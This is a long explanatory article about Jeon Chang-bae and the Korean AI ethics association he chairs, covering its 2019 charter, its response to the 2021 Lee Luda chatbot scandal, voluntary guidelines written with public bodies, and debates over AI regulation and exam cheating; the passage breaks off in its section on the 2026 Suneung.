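# Jeon Chang-bae and the Korea AI Ethics Association: career, public work and views on AI regulation

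## Jeon's career and the founding of the association

Jeon Chang-bae (전창배) chairs the International Association for Artificial Intelligence and Ethics (IAAE, 국제인공지능윤리협회), a South Korean non-profit that writes voluntary guidelines on AI, often with public bodies. AI ethics refers to the principles and practices people use to try to prevent harm from the development and use of AI.

Korean institutions emphasize different aspects of AI ethics. *Why AI Ethicists Constantly Challenge*, LG AI Research's profile of two of its ethicists, defines AI ethics in terms of responsible and fair development and use. The Ministry of Science and ICT chose human dignity, the common good and sustainability as the core values of the national principles it issued on 24 August 2026. Lee (2026), in *Korea sets national principles for AI ethics*, describes these principles as a non-binding common reference.

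In *한국, 미국·중국보다 AI 규제 안해…안전 고민하는 컨트롤타워 세워야*, a long interview for the online newspaper Pressian, the reporter 박 (2026) quotes Jeon as calling prevention the core of AI ethics. Jeon argued that AI affects people far more than other technologies do, for good in mathematics and medicine and for ill in war and hacking. Jeon also said that AI develops so fast that citizens, companies and the government have barely noticed its ethical side, so harm tends to occur before anyone has prepared for it. The claim about the government is hard to take literally, since the ministry had published its principles little more than three months earlier, but it makes more sense as a complaint about what officials do in practice.

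The same interview suggests why Korean media turn to Jeon. Pressian was running a series on the aftermath of AI cheating in the Suneung, the national university entrance exam, and asked Jeon about ethics and regulation. 박 introduced Jeon by position at the association and by its recent work, which included an agreement with the city of Seoul and guidelines for schools and on children's rights. The introduction mentions no degree, company or professorship. Jeon's standing with the paper seems to come from running an organisation that works almost entirely on AI ethics and regulation.

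That introduction does not describe Jeon's education, earlier jobs or entry into AI ethics, and neither do the reports on the association's agreements of 2020, 2022 and 2023 and its 2025 conference. These sources also do not mention a teaching post, a book, a newspaper column or a personal seat on a government committee. The association handled all the dealings with public bodies that they describe, and it signed the agreements in its own name.

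### The 2019 charter

The earliest dated record of the association is the Charter of Artificial Intelligence Ethics, which it published in October 2019. It was then called the Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association (KAIEA, 한국인공지능윤리협회). Its founding date, founders and exact legal form are undocumented, though 박 describes it as a non-profit.

*The Threat of AI and Our Response* (Hwang and Park, 2020), by two researchers at the Korea Institute of Public Administration, compares seven Korean AI charters, including the association's. The association's charter had 5 chapters and 37 articles, and its purpose was to recognise the adverse effects and risks of AI and find ways to respond to them. Several charters came before it, including one for robots that a government ministry drafted in 2007 and one that the internet company Kakao published for its algorithms in January 2018. Public bodies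 were involved in five of the seven charters and Kakao wrote another, so the association's was the only one from neither a company nor the state.

It was also the broadest of the seven charters by Hwang and Park's classification, with provisions on thirteen of their fourteen topics. Its first chapter deals with human benefit, human dignity and human control over AI. The second covers discrimination, explainable algorithms, personal data, malfunctions and the monitoring of products after sale. Later articles cover legal responsibility when something goes wrong and consumers' ability to find out whether a product uses AI.

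Hwang and Park separately mention the association's provision that every AI system should have a kill switch, a means of shutting it down. The association reasoned that a system able to learn by itself may learn to do something its makers never intended. In 2019, this concern about loss of control was less common in Korean documents than concerns about bias or privacy.

The only topic missing from the charter is people's skill in using AI. This is a little surprising in hindsight, because teaching became a regular part of the association's work. It promised classes for Seoul residents in 2022 and helped write a guideline on AI literacy for schools in 2026.

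Hwang and Park judged that Korea's charters as a group dealt worst with the loss of jobs to AI. They found the texts adequate on lethal weapons but inconsistent with practice, because South Korea had been developing an armed robot for its border with North Korea since 2006. They suggested that this gap between the texts and practice might exist because nobody has to obey a charter. Jeon has since spoken about job losses, telling 박 in 2026 that everyone, including manual workers, would eventually lose work to AI and that government and business had to deal with the consequences.

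### A new name and several chairmen

On 14 October 2020, the association announced an agreement with the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada (APF Canada), a Vancouver organisation that works on Canada's relations with Asia. According to their joint release (APF Canada, 2020), the partners would exchange information, hold conferences and do joint research. They also planned to work with the United Nations and other international organisations on global AI ethics guidelines and on making them standard. The release covers only plans, which were ambitious for an association whose charter was a year old.

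The association still had "Korea" in its name at that point and in 2021, when it issued a statement on the chatbot Lee Luda. By August 2022 it was signing agreements as the IAAE. No announcement or explanation of the change has been found. The evidence that this is one body under two names is circumstantial but good, because the Korean names differ only in their first word, 한국 ("Korea") in the earlier name and 국제 ("international") in the later one, and Jeon acted for the organisation under both. The similarly named Korean Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethics is a different body. It dates from 2020, according to Asia Economy, by which time Jeon's association had published its charter.

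It is hard to tell from English-language reports who runs the association, because they use the same few words for different posts. A Korean association can have both a *hoejang* (회장), its president, and an *isajang* (이사장), who chairs its board, and translators turn either one into "chairman". *Isajang* also contains the word *isa*, a board member or director, which probably explains why Jeon is sometimes called "Director".

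In 2020 the *hoejang* was Lee Chung-ho (이청호), whom APF Canada called "Chairman" in English. Jeon's name appears only at the foot of the Korean text, as the press contact, which does not establish what office Jeon held at the time. In 2022, Lim's *Seoul Digital Foundation, Joint Collaboration with the International Association for Artificial Intelligence* called Jeon "Chairman" in a photo caption and "Director" in the article itself, and listed Hwang Min-su as vice chairman.

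The titles are most confusing in coverage of the 2025 conference. Venture Square's *The International Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association Holds the '2025 ASC Conference'* (2025) first calls Kim Myung-joo "Chairman" and Jeon "Director", then calls Jeon "Chairman" a few paragraphs later. 박, writing in Korean, gives Jeon's title as *isajang*. The simplest explanation is that Kim had become *hoejang*, the post Lee held in 2020, while Jeon chaired the board, but the English report alone is not enough to confirm this.

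Kim also directs the AI Safety Research Institute, which Venture Square counts among the public institutions at the conference, and spoke there as its director. Having the head of the country's public AI safety institute as an officer tied the association more closely to the state than any cooperation agreement would.

### Agreements and conferences

The agreement that first shows the association under its new name was with the Seoul Digital Foundation, a body of the Seoul city government. The two signed it on 16 August 2022. Lim lists four areas of cooperation:

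- joint research on the ethics of AI and of the metaverse, the shared virtual worlds that were then attracting heavy investment;
- training of specialists in digital ethics;
- classes for Seoul residents;
- conferences, public events and hearings.

Jeon's comment on the occasion was almost entirely about benefits. He said that cities and their residents generate large amounts of data, which a city could use with AI and metaverse technology to solve its problems and improve people's lives. Kang Yo-sik, the foundation's head, said that ethics had to spread along with the technology. Readers who know Jeon only from the 2026 interviews might have expected him to raise ethics and Kang to describe the benefits.

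In February 2023 the association signed an agreement with two companies, Genesis Lab and the specialist news outlet The AI. The most complete account is Meta-Guide's repost of a Seoul Economic Daily report, *IAAE-Genesis Lab-The AI signed an MOU for business cooperation on AI*. Genesis Lab sells software that conducts and assesses video job interviews, and more than 100 large companies and public institutions had used it, including Hyundai Motor and the army. The partners agreed to study the ethical problems of interactive AI, which converses directly with people, before those problems arose, and then to publish joint guidelines and standards. Genesis Lab was to build the resulting procedures into its products, and the partners hoped to share what they learned with companies worldwide.

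Hiring was a sensible place to start because applicants rejected by software may never learn why. South Korea's AI Basic Act, the framework law in force since 22 January 2026, now classes hiring systems as high-impact AI, meaning systems that may seriously affect people's lives or rights. But the arrangement had an obvious weakness, because Genesis Lab would help write the standards for a market in which it was selling, and Jeon welcomed it as a leader of that market. Meta-Guide's text mentions no outside review and no deadline for the standards. The chief executive of The AI was Hwang Min-soo, and the association's vice chairman the previous August had the same name, spelled differently. If they are the same person, two of the three signatories already shared a senior figure.

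The association also holds a conference for companies called AI Safety Compass. The second was on 27 November 2025 at Google's start-up campus in Gangnam, Seoul, co-hosted by a company called Team Cookie. About 130 people came, from finance, education, law and other fields. The theme was how companies could stay competitive as AI changed. The conference was timely, since the AI Basic Act would take effect within two months.

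Three of the speakers whom Venture Square names came from public institutions. Gong Jin-ho of the Ministry of Science and ICT presented the government's plan to make the country one of the world's top three in AI through computing infrastructure, training and research. Lee Kyung-ha of the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information described the use of large language models to automate scientific work from start to finish. Only Kim Myung-joo, in Venture Square's summary, spoke mainly about safety. Kim said that leading companies abroad set up risk management systems before bringing a technology to market, and argued that safety could therefore make the country more competitive.

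The other four speakers came from companies and talked about practice:

- Han Young-seop of the telecoms company LG U+ presented technology against voice phishing, fraud by telephone.
- Joo Hyung-min of the recruitment company Wanted Lab explained how a business can bring AI into its own operations.
- Hwang Min-young of Select Star covered ways of keeping AI systems accurate and stable.
- Pyo Cheol-min of AI3 dealt with personal data and internal controls in a chatbot service for companies.

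In several of these talks, the speakers also presented their own products. Venture Square names nobody from a consumer group, trade union or university teaching staff, so the programme had no evident spokesperson for the people on whom such systems are used.

Jeon said that generative AI was quickly changing daily life and industry, and that it was time for business and society to decide together on the direction of ethics and law. Jeon hoped the conference would bring industry's views into the detailed policies that would follow once the Act was in force. Venture Square quotes no call from Jeon for heavier penalties and no complaint that the Act was too weak, though Jeon made that complaint a year later.

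Jeon was still chair of the association when 박 conducted the interview at an office in Jongno, central Seoul, on 1 December 2026. The association still aimed, according to the paper, to develop AI technology and AI ethics in harmony. In the interview, Jeon accused the government of mistaking regulation for an obstacle to industry.

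## The Lee Luda chatbot affair of 2021

In January 2021, Jeon and the association took a public position on Lee Luda (이루다, also written Iruda), a chatbot that the Seoul startup Scatter Lab had released on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. The company gave Luda the persona of a 20-year-old female university student and promoted it as people's first AI friend.

Luda's casual, slangy Korean came from private conversations. Scatter Lab already ran an app called Science of Love, to which people uploaded their chats from KakaoTalk, the messaging service that more than 90% of South Koreans use. For about $4.50, the app estimated whether the other person had romantic feelings for them. It relied on signs such as reply times and who texted first, according to Oh's 2025 study of the affair, *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics*.

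According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*, a summary of the privacy regulator's findings, Scatter Lab trained Luda's language model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users of Science of Love and a similar app, Text At. It also put about 100 million messages from the apps, all written by women in their twenties, into a database, and Luda answered people by selecting one of them. If the summary's description is complete, real women had typed everything Luda said.

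Reports differ on how many people used the chatbot. In The Korea Times, Lee Hyo-jin's *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics* gives more than 750,000 users in three weeks, over 80% of them teenagers. The newspaper's editorial *Chatbot controversy* gives over 400,000. The lower number may be an earlier count, since Oh cites 350,000 users within a few days of the launch.

### What went wrong

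The trouble started on 30 December, when a user posted about sexualising Luda on Arca.live, an online forum used mostly by men. People there and on similar sites shared guides to making the chatbot a "sex slave". Scatter Lab kept the service running and issued a defensive statement on 8 January.

Other users then found that Luda made hateful remarks when they asked it about minorities. It said of lesbians, "I hate them, they are creepy", and called disabled people "wrong". It gave similar answers about Black people and seats reserved for pregnant women. According to Lee Hyo-jin, Scatter Lab first responded that Luda filtered certain keywords and would settle down with more training.

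The third problem was privacy. Luda sometimes gave out what looked like real people's names, addresses and bank account details. Choi Eun-young reported in *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?* that Science of Love users had concluded that their own chats had leaked, and that by 10 January a growing number of people online wanted the service suspended. Even if the users had agreed to Scatter Lab's terms, the people they had chatted with had not, and had no way of knowing what had happened to their messages.

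### The association's statement and Jeon's argument

The association issued its statement on 11 January, under its earlier name. Lim Juhyung quotes it in *'Iruda' Engulfed in Discrimination and Hate Controversy*. The association asked Scatter Lab to suspend the service, which it had launched without following AI ethics guidelines, and to relaunch it only after applying them and making improvements. It blamed the biased answers on poor cleaning and selection of the training data. It also said that users had duties, and that sexually harassing a chatbot was an ethical problem even if it was legal.

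The quoted passages do not identify the guidelines. They could be the association's own 2019 charter, which already covered discrimination and personal data, or the government's first ethical standards for AI, issued in December 2020, the month Luda launched. This uncertainty makes it harder to judge whether Scatter Lab later did what the association wanted.

Jeon gave Lee Hyo-jin a somewhat different explanation, holding the company fundamentally responsible because it had released the product before it was ready. Deep learning, the technique behind Luda, can produce results that are hard to predict or explain, so Jeon thought the developers should have run enough simulations and beta tests (trials with a limited group of users) before opening the service to the public.

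The association's diagnosis and Jeon's seem to explain different failures. Better data cleaning would have removed many of the names and addresses, which software can search for, but it would have been less effective against the remark about lesbians. "I hate them, they are creepy" is harmless when said about spiders, so a filter would be unlikely to delete it. It becomes hate speech when a model selects it as the answer to a question about lesbians, and testers who asked Luda such questions would probably have found the problem quickly. Oh doubts that couples' chats contained much hatred of gay people, which is consistent with this explanation, but Scatter Lab never released the data needed to check it.

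In response to users' abuse of Luda, Jeon said that schools should teach the side effects of misusing technology, especially since many young people would grow up to become developers. Schools were a reasonable place to start because so many teenagers used Luda, but lessons would not have prevented the hateful answers. Some users boasted of having trained Luda to talk about sex, but Oh points out that it did not learn from conversations after its release. Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft shut down in 2016 after 16 hours of racist and misogynistic posts, did learn from its conversations with users.

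In their quoted comments, Jeon and the association did not discuss the choice of persona. Lee Jae-woong, former chief executive of the car-sharing company Socar, asked why the developers had made Luda a 20-year-old woman when women of that age were already easy targets for sexual harassment in Korea. Scatter Lab's chief product officer said most of the development team were women, who felt better able to write a female character, and that the main audience was teenage girls and women in their twenties and thirties. Oh finds this explanation inadequate and notes that the chief executive, the co-founders and most of the company's engineers were men.

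Scatter Lab decided to suspend Luda on the afternoon of 11 January, the same day as the association's statement. None of the reports credits the association with the decision. Users had been demanding a suspension since at least the day before, and Lim Juhyung reports that the Personal Information Protection Commission, the national privacy regulator, had begun to look into the case that day. Oh attributes the shutdown mainly to the privacy allegations and the authorities' involvement.

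The company apologised for Luda's discriminatory remarks, said they did not reflect its values and promised to bring the service back after improving it. It maintained that its use of the messages fell within the privacy policy that Science of Love users had accepted, and regretted only that it had not explained this well enough. It also insisted that no identifiable information had leaked, because it had deleted names, phone numbers and addresses beforehand. Kim Jong-yoon, the chief executive, compared Luda to a young child who had not yet learned what was rude. Oh objects that this comparison spreads the developers' responsibility over everyone who talked to the chatbot.

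### Civic groups ask for law

Other organisations wanted much more than the association did. On 13 January, four civic groups, including the lawyers' association Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, called for a thorough investigation and strict punishment. Choi Seok-jin reports in *Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy Urge Thorough Investigation* that the groups thought ethics should not depend on companies' goodwill and society needed clear legal norms to control AI.

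On 3 February, the four groups and a coalition campaigning for an anti-discrimination law took the case to the National Human Rights Commission. They argued that Luda was more than an individual violation, because the country had loosened its rules on the commercial use of personal data while having none on AI or automated decisions. Lee Gwan-ju, in *Preventing the Abuse of Artificial Intelligence Technology*, lists what they asked the commission to recommend:

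- compensation for the victims;
- impact assessments and audits of AI systems;
- an equality act that would cover discrimination by AI;
- a right to refuse profiling and automated decisions;
- tighter rules on consent and on pseudonymised data, meaning data without direct identifiers;
- guidelines that companies would have to follow.

The outcome of the complaint is undocumented.

The association and the civic groups both thought Scatter Lab had acted badly, and both wanted guidelines. The association asked one company to apply guidelines that carried no penalty, while the civic groups wanted binding rules for every company. Scatter Lab could act on the association's request immediately, whereas an equality act needed a parliamentary majority. But the request relied on the company to decide when it had done enough. Jeon has kept the same priorities since, telling 박 in 2026 that guidelines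 should come first and that law should deal with harms they cannot prevent.

### The fine and the lawsuit

On 28 April 2021, the privacy regulator announced that it had found eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act and ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won, then about $92,900. Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* describes the payment as the first Korean penalty for indiscriminate use of personal data by an AI company.

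The most important finding was about consent. The privacy policies of Science of Love and Text At listed "new service development" among the uses of people's data, and Scatter Lab treated logging in as agreement. The regulator ruled that nobody could have foreseen from those words that their private messages would go into a chatbot, and that the company had therefore used the data beyond the purpose for which it collected them. The regulator's chairman, Yoon Jong-in, said that even the experts disagreed about the case.

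The regulator also found that Scatter Lab had neither deleted nor encrypted names, phone numbers and addresses before training the model, despite its claim to have removed personal details. Scatter Lab had also posted 1,431 messages containing 22 first names and 34 locations on the code-sharing site GitHub. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) adds that the company had collected data on about 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent, including 39,000 through Luda itself. The company accepted responsibility and promised to restrict its services for children of that age.

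The fine came to about 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each of the 600,000 people whose messages went into the model. All eight violations concerned personal data, so Scatter Lab was not fined for Luda's hateful remarks. Only voluntary standards of the kind the association had invoked covered such remarks, which supports the civic groups' complaint about the lack of law.

About 300 users joined the first round of a collective lawsuit in January 2021, according to Kang's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*. Scatter Lab planned to destroy the model and the reply database after the regulator's investigation, so the users first asked the court to preserve the data as evidence.

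The Seoul Eastern District Court ruled in the plaintiffs' favour on 12 June 2025. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* records that the court rejected the company's arguments that it had pseudonymised the data sufficiently and that training a chatbot counted as scientific research, which needs no consent. The awards ranged from 100,000 to 400,000 won per person, so even the smallest was nearly 600 times the fine per user. In July, Lee Wooyoung (2025) reported in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* that Scatter Lab had appealed. The result of the appeal is undocumented.

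Parliament has since relaxed the rule that Scatter Lab broke, which limits the use of personal data to the purpose for which it was collected. From 9 March 2027, companies may use data collected for another purpose to develop AI if the regulator approves (방 (2026), in *[디엘지 law 인사이트] 개인정보를 활용한 AI 학습, 반드시 동의가 필요할까?*). The company must have collected the data lawfully, show that anonymised or pseudonymised data would not work, and provide safeguards. Scatter Lab's collection of children's data would probably have failed the first requirement.

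### The checklist and the relaunch

Scatter Lab published its own ethical guidelines in early 2022, then replaced them with a fuller "AI Chatbot Ethics Checklist". It wrote the checklist with the Korea Information Society Development Institute, a state research body, and with academics, lawyers and civic organisations. The company based it on the ten requirements in the government's 2020 standards, including privacy, respect for diversity, safety and transparency.

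Cha reported in *Ministry of Science and ICT Holds 2nd Artificial Intelligence Ethics Policy Forum* that Scatter Lab discussed a draft at a science ministry forum on 8 June 2022, when it was piloting a new version of the chatbot. Kim Jong-yoon presented the final draft at the next forum on 26 August. Luda 2.0 was in open beta by then, according to Cha in *The Homework Left by 'Iruda'*, and was fully released late that year.

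Scatter Lab formally met the association's conditions for the relaunch. It had taken the service down, adopted ethics guidelines and tested the new version with users, as Jeon had wanted. However, the pilot and the beta test began before the checklist was final, so the order was looser than the association had asked for. It is much less clear whether the guidelines changed how Luda behaved. The association has issued no known verdict, and Oh examined the checklist but did not assess the new chatbot in detail.

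Oh is mostly critical of the checklist. It mentions sexual harassment once, and only to say that the company had considered the issue seriously and was still thinking about it. Oh argues that Scatter Lab treated the affair as an engineering problem, to be solved with better data handling and training, and never reconsidered the young female persona. The same criticism applies to the association's conditions, at least as the press reported them, since a company could meet them without changing the persona.

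### The effect on Korean AI ethics

Korean organisations had been writing AI ethics principles for years before the Luda affair, and the government's standards came out just before it. The affair gave those texts a case that ordinary people cared about. Oh writes that it "inaugurated" national debate about AI ethics in South Korea, though this is true only of public attention. Cha wrote in *Controversy Over Hate and Racist Remarks* in May 2021 that the affair had produced a consensus on the need to discuss ethical standards.

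The immediate policy response was closer to the association's approach than to the civic groups'. On 13 May 2021, the science ministry announced a strategy for trustworthy AI that relied on companies to regulate themselves, with state support for startups. On 31 May, the privacy regulator issued a self-checklist for AI developers, which Koo linked directly to the affair in *Preventing a Second Lee Ruda Incident*. In September 2023, the Korea Internet Self-governance Organization (KISO) published voluntary chatbot guidelines for its members. KISO (2023) described them as the first from a private body specifically for chatbots, and listed Scatter Lab, Naver and Kakao among the companies on its new-technology committee.

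The association's point about users also later appeared in national policy. The government's principles of August 2026 make users, as well as developers and providers, responsible for the ethical use of AI, according to Money Today's *Government finalizes AI ethics principles* (2026). There is no evidence that the ministry took the idea from the association.

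## Voluntary guidelines written with public bodies

Jeon explained this preference for guidelines most fully in the Pressian interview of 4 December 2026. Jeon said that AI is spreading across the whole world, so no single government or company can deal with the harms alone. Citizens, companies and states have to discuss the risks, agree on a response and carry it out. Since law cannot regulate everything, Jeon would begin with guidelines. They carry no penalty, but writing them lets people work out in advance which kinds of AI might cause which harms. Companies can use them to make better products, and users can learn about a risk before they encounter it.

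Jeon also said that guidelines cannot prevent every harm and that law has to deal with the rest, chiefly crimes such as secretly filming people with smart glasses or making sexual deepfakes. Much harmful conduct falls short of a crime, including remarks like Luda's, and in those cases Jeon's approach works only if companies choose to follow the guideline.

Of the benefits Jeon lists, the discussion has some value even if nobody reads the finished guideline, because it takes place during drafting. Better products and better-informed users require somebody to read the guideline and act on it.

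### The Jeonbuk guideline for schools

The Jeonbuk AI Literacy Education Guideline, for schools in a south-western province of South Korea, is the best documented of the association's recent texts. The provincial education office announced it on 4 August 2026 and applied it from 1 September. According to *전북교육청, 전국 최초 'AI 교육' 가이드라인 제정* (김양근, 2026), the office thought AI was spreading through schools so quickly that they needed a common basis for using it properly. It also wanted to connect AI literacy with the digital skills in the national curriculum.

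The office worked with the association to set up a drafting committee of three internal and six external members. The committee studied material from other education offices and had practising teachers review the articles. The committee members' names are undocumented, so it is unclear how much of the text the association wrote. The office called the guideline the first of its kind in the country, but that claim must be fairly narrow if other offices already had relevant material.

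The guideline has 7 chapters and 20 articles. Its five principles are human agency, critical checking, responsible use, protection of students' rights and emotional safety, and a local style of AI education that links the humanities, ecology and industry. It sets out separate roles for students, parents, teachers, schools and the education office. The most concrete provisions are these:

- People should check AI answers against official sources, because the answers may be false or biased.
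- Anyone who uses AI in an assignment or assessment should state which service they used, for what purpose and how far.
- Nobody should synthesise another person's face or voice without permission.
- Teachers may plan lessons with AI but should make the final checks and decisions themselves.
- Teachers should not use AI to write the descriptive parts of student records.

Another chapter, on access, calls for support for poorer students, students from migrant families, those in special education and young people outside school.

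The guideline's disclosure rule could change classroom practice. Suppose a student writes an essay about pollution in a local river and asks a chatbot for objections to the argument. Under the guideline, the student would name the chatbot in a note and explain that it supplied the objections but not the wording. The teacher could then mark the student's own reasoning without having to guess what the student had done, and could ask in class whether the student understood the objections. If the chatbot also supplied pollution figures, the student should check them against an official source.

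Whether students write such notes probably depends on how the notes affect their marks. If teachers mark down work for disclosed AI use, honest students will get lower marks than those who hide theirs. 김양근 mentions no rule about this, and schools may adapt the guideline to their own circumstances.

The rule on student records would affect teachers more. Korean universities use these records in admissions, so a chatbot's comment could influence whether a student is admitted. A teacher who had been drafting thirty such comments with AI would have to write them unaided, which takes far longer.

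The education office describes the guideline as a self-regulatory norm without legal force, and the guideline neither bans nor requires any particular AI service. The office chose to make it voluntary. Unlike the association, the office has authority over its schools, so it could probably have made at least the rule on student records compulsory. The advantage of a voluntary guideline is that the office can easily change the text, which it has promised to review at least once a year.

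### The children's charter

In October 2026, the association and the children's charity ChildFund Korea (초록우산) adopted a charter on AI based on children's rights. 박 mentions it in a single clause. The charter's provisions, drafters and intended audience are undocumented, as is which organisation proposed it. A charter from two private bodies cannot by itself bind anyone else, but it might contain commitments that the charity or the association has to keep.

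The charity's website carries a Korean version, 초록우산's *제1차 AI 거버넌스 글로벌 대화 속 아동을 위한 실질적 성과 도출 촉구*, of a joint statement addressed to governments before the first United Nations dialogue on AI governance. The English text, 5Rights Foundation's *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children* (2026), argues that there are already enough principles, commitments and guidance: "The challenge is no longer knowing what to do. It is doing it." It notes that international law already obliges states to protect children's rights in the digital world.

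The charity adopted another statement of principles about three months later, which is a little awkward. The charter could still be useful if it turned those general principles into instructions that Korean companies could follow, such as what a chatbot should do when a child mentions self-harm, but nobody can tell whether it does without seeing the text.

On 1 July 2026, at an event in the National Assembly's office building, Park Hyung-bin, a professor of ethics education at Seoul National University of Education, called for a clause in the AI Basic Act to protect children and adolescents. 김미정 (2026), in *[현장] 박형빈 서울교대 "AI 기본법에 아동·청소년 보호 조항 필요"*, reports Park's reasoning that AI and digital platforms affect the thinking and emotions of children who are still developing, so children need separate protection and a separate assessment of those effects. This is hard to reconcile with Jeon's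 view that guidelines should come before law. Children are less able than adults to act on a warning, which weakens one of the benefits Jeon expects from guidelines. A company that profits from children's attention also has a reason to ignore voluntary advice.

### The agreement with Seoul

The association signed an agreement with the city of Seoul in December 2025, after a 2022 agreement with the Seoul Digital Foundation. 박 cites the city agreement as an example of the association's help in drawing up AI ethics guidelines, but no terms, timetable or resulting guideline are documented.

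Seoul already had guidelines on generative AI, the kind that produces writing or images. The Seoul Digital Foundation issued them on 26 October 2023, according to its *Announcement of ethics guidelines* (2023). They had nine basic principles, from which the foundation derived three main requirements for different types of risk. The announcement was part of a project to make AI an ordinary part of residents' lives, and the foundation also promised to teach citizens about ethics. There is no sign that the association helped to write the guidelines, although it and the foundation had been partners for over a year. The 2025 agreement may have been meant to update them or to produce new ones.

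By the autumn of 2026, the discussion in Seoul had moved on from writing principles. 정 (2026), in *AI 도입보다 중요한 건 신뢰”…서울형 AI 윤리 해법 찾는다*, describes a forum that the Seoul AI Foundation held with the newspaper Electronic Times on 7 October. Speakers called for a working system in which the city would examine an AI product's risks before adopting it, monitor it for problems in use and improve the rules based on what it learned. A guideline that only tells officials to be fair and transparent does not provide such a system. Kim Myung-joo sat on the closing panel, but Jeon was not among the panellists named.

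### The national principles

The national AI ethics principles that the government issued in August 2026 are also voluntary. They replace the 2020 standards and are based on Article 27 of the AI Basic Act, according to 정 (2026), *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 제정…인간중심성·안전성·신뢰성 등 7대 원칙 제시*. The principles are a useful test of Jeon's argument because far more is known about them than about the charter or the Seoul agreement.

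The science ministry published a first draft of its revised AI ethics principles in May 2026 and received 116 written opinions. It then made accountability a separate principle, according to *과기정통부, AI 윤리원칙 6년 만에 손질... '국민 우려 해소'에 방점* (최, 2026). On 14 August, the ministry and a state research institute held a public debate on the second draft. Kim Kyung-man, the ministry's head of AI policy, said there that the content of the principles mattered, but that setting them through wide participation and debate mattered more, which is much the same case Jeon makes for guidelines.

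The final text, 관계부처 합동's *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026), a joint document of the ministries concerned, sets out seven principles under its three values of dignity, the common good and sustainability:

- human-centredness;
- privacy protection;
- fairness and inclusiveness;
- accountability;
- safety;
- reliability;
- transparency.

An annex explains what each principle means for suppliers of AI, for users, and for government and society. The ministries state that the principles have no legal force and do not replace any law, and that the annex should not be read as adding duties. They also decline to rank the principles. A school chatbot that watches for signs of self-harm, for example, may make students safer but reduce their privacy, and the school and its supplier would have to decide for themselves how to balance the two.

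In The Korea Times' *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*, Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs a centre for AI and data policy at Gachon University, criticised the principles as a broad declaration of values with no sanctions for those who ignore them. An unnamed industry official said that companies developing AI had to follow such practices anyway, so the principles would have little practical effect.

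The Luda affair suggests that the official was only partly right. The privacy principle, that suppliers should use personal data only for a defined purpose, adds little because it repeats the legal rule that Scatter Lab broke. But under the annex, suppliers should also check whether a running system repeatedly discriminates or encourages hatred, and fix the problems they find. This goes further than the law and would have covered Luda's hateful remarks, though a company can ignore it without penalty.

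The government answered that more detailed material would follow. It plans guidance based on cases and self-checklists for particular sectors, and 최 adds a commentary and teaching materials on AI ethics for different audiences. This would address the complaint about detail, but the guidelines would still lack force because companies could ignore the checklists as well as the principles.

However, Choi wanted industries and companies to write concrete codes of conduct for their own services, rather than face penalties, because ethical problems differ so much from one use of AI to another. This is the best argument for the association's kind of work. The national annex tells users to review AI output in light of their purpose and consult other material where necessary. The Jeonbuk guideline tells students to use official sources and to write down which service helped and how. A teacher can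 see whether a student has written this down, but would find it hard to tell whether the student used official sources.

The ministries expect each field's ethics standards and guidelines to build on the national principles. The Jeonbuk guideline came out about three weeks before those principles, so its first yearly review would be the natural time to compare the two.

None of the reports on the national principles names Jeon or the association as a participant or a critic. The association may have sent one of the 116 opinions, but there is no record of who wrote them. The association's absence from the coverage is still noticeable, because it had a charter from 2019 and was finishing its school guideline that summer.

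### Evidence of changed practice

There is no published evidence that any of these documents has changed how people build or use AI. It is early to expect any for the children's charter and the national principles, and it is unclear whether the Seoul agreement has produced a guideline.

The follow-up in Jeonbuk is the most substantial. On 4 November 2026, the education office announced that it was sending every school in the province a book of commentary and advice on the guideline (김재복, 2026, *전북교육청, AI 리터러시 교육 가이드라인 현장 적용 돕는다*). The explanations will make the rules easier for teachers to apply. But sending the book does not show that anyone has read it, and no figures exist on how many students disclose their use of AI or how many teachers have stopped using it for student records.

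Later that month the office set out a training programme for all its teachers (박종수, 2026, *전북교육청, 모든 교원 'AI 교육역량' 높인다*). The basic course will start with a unit on when to use AI and when not to, in groups of about twenty. The advanced course follows the rule that the teacher comes first in assessment and AI assists, which matches the guideline's provision on final decisions. But the office presented the programme as fulfilling one of the superintendent's election pledges, so it might have happened without the guideline.

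The national principles were also part of a lecture to 70 teachers and education officials at a training day on the island of Jeju on 1 October (현, 2026, *제주도교육청 '윤리적인 인공지능' 역량 강화 교육*). Jeon hopes guidelines will create this sort of awareness, but what the audience did with it afterwards is unknown.

The Jeonbuk office may produce the first useful numbers, because it plans to measure teachers' skills before and after every course. Regular courses begin in March 2027. The results will show whether teachers learned from the training. To find out whether the guideline works, the office would also have to look at students' assignments and at how teachers write their records.

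## Exam cheating and the case for stricter AI rules in Korea

Jeon's sharpest criticism of the government followed the Suneung of 19 November 2026, which more than half a million people were due to sit. The main worry that year was smart glasses, which look much like ordinary glasses but contain a camera. Some models also show text on the lens or play sound, so a candidate can photograph a question, send it to an AI service and receive the answer during the exam.

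### Six months of warnings

In May, examiners caught someone wearing smart glasses at the TOEIC, a widely used English test. It was the first such case in Korea, according to *18분 만에 수능 96점?* (손, 2026), and by July at least one Seoul high school had banned AI glasses from its end-of-term exams. At the start of August, *As AI glasses get harder to detect, universities scramble* (Jung, 2026) described a string of recent cases.

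Two more cases followed in university admissions tests. The University of Seoul caught a candidate on 3 October and barred the person from its entrance exams for three years. Yonsei University caught another on 10 October. Its supervisors had checked candidates beforehand, but this one reportedly changed glasses after the test began (Jung, 2026, *AI glasses raise cheating fears ahead of CSAT, putting teachers under pressure*). The Yonsei case raised doubts about the education ministry's plan to check glasses before each session of the Suneung.

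Choi Kyo-jin, the education minister, told parliament on 7 October that radio detectors might give false results in different exam rooms. Supervisors therefore had to rely on their eyes and training videos. A teachers' union started a petition for extra staff and clear rules on disputes with candidates.

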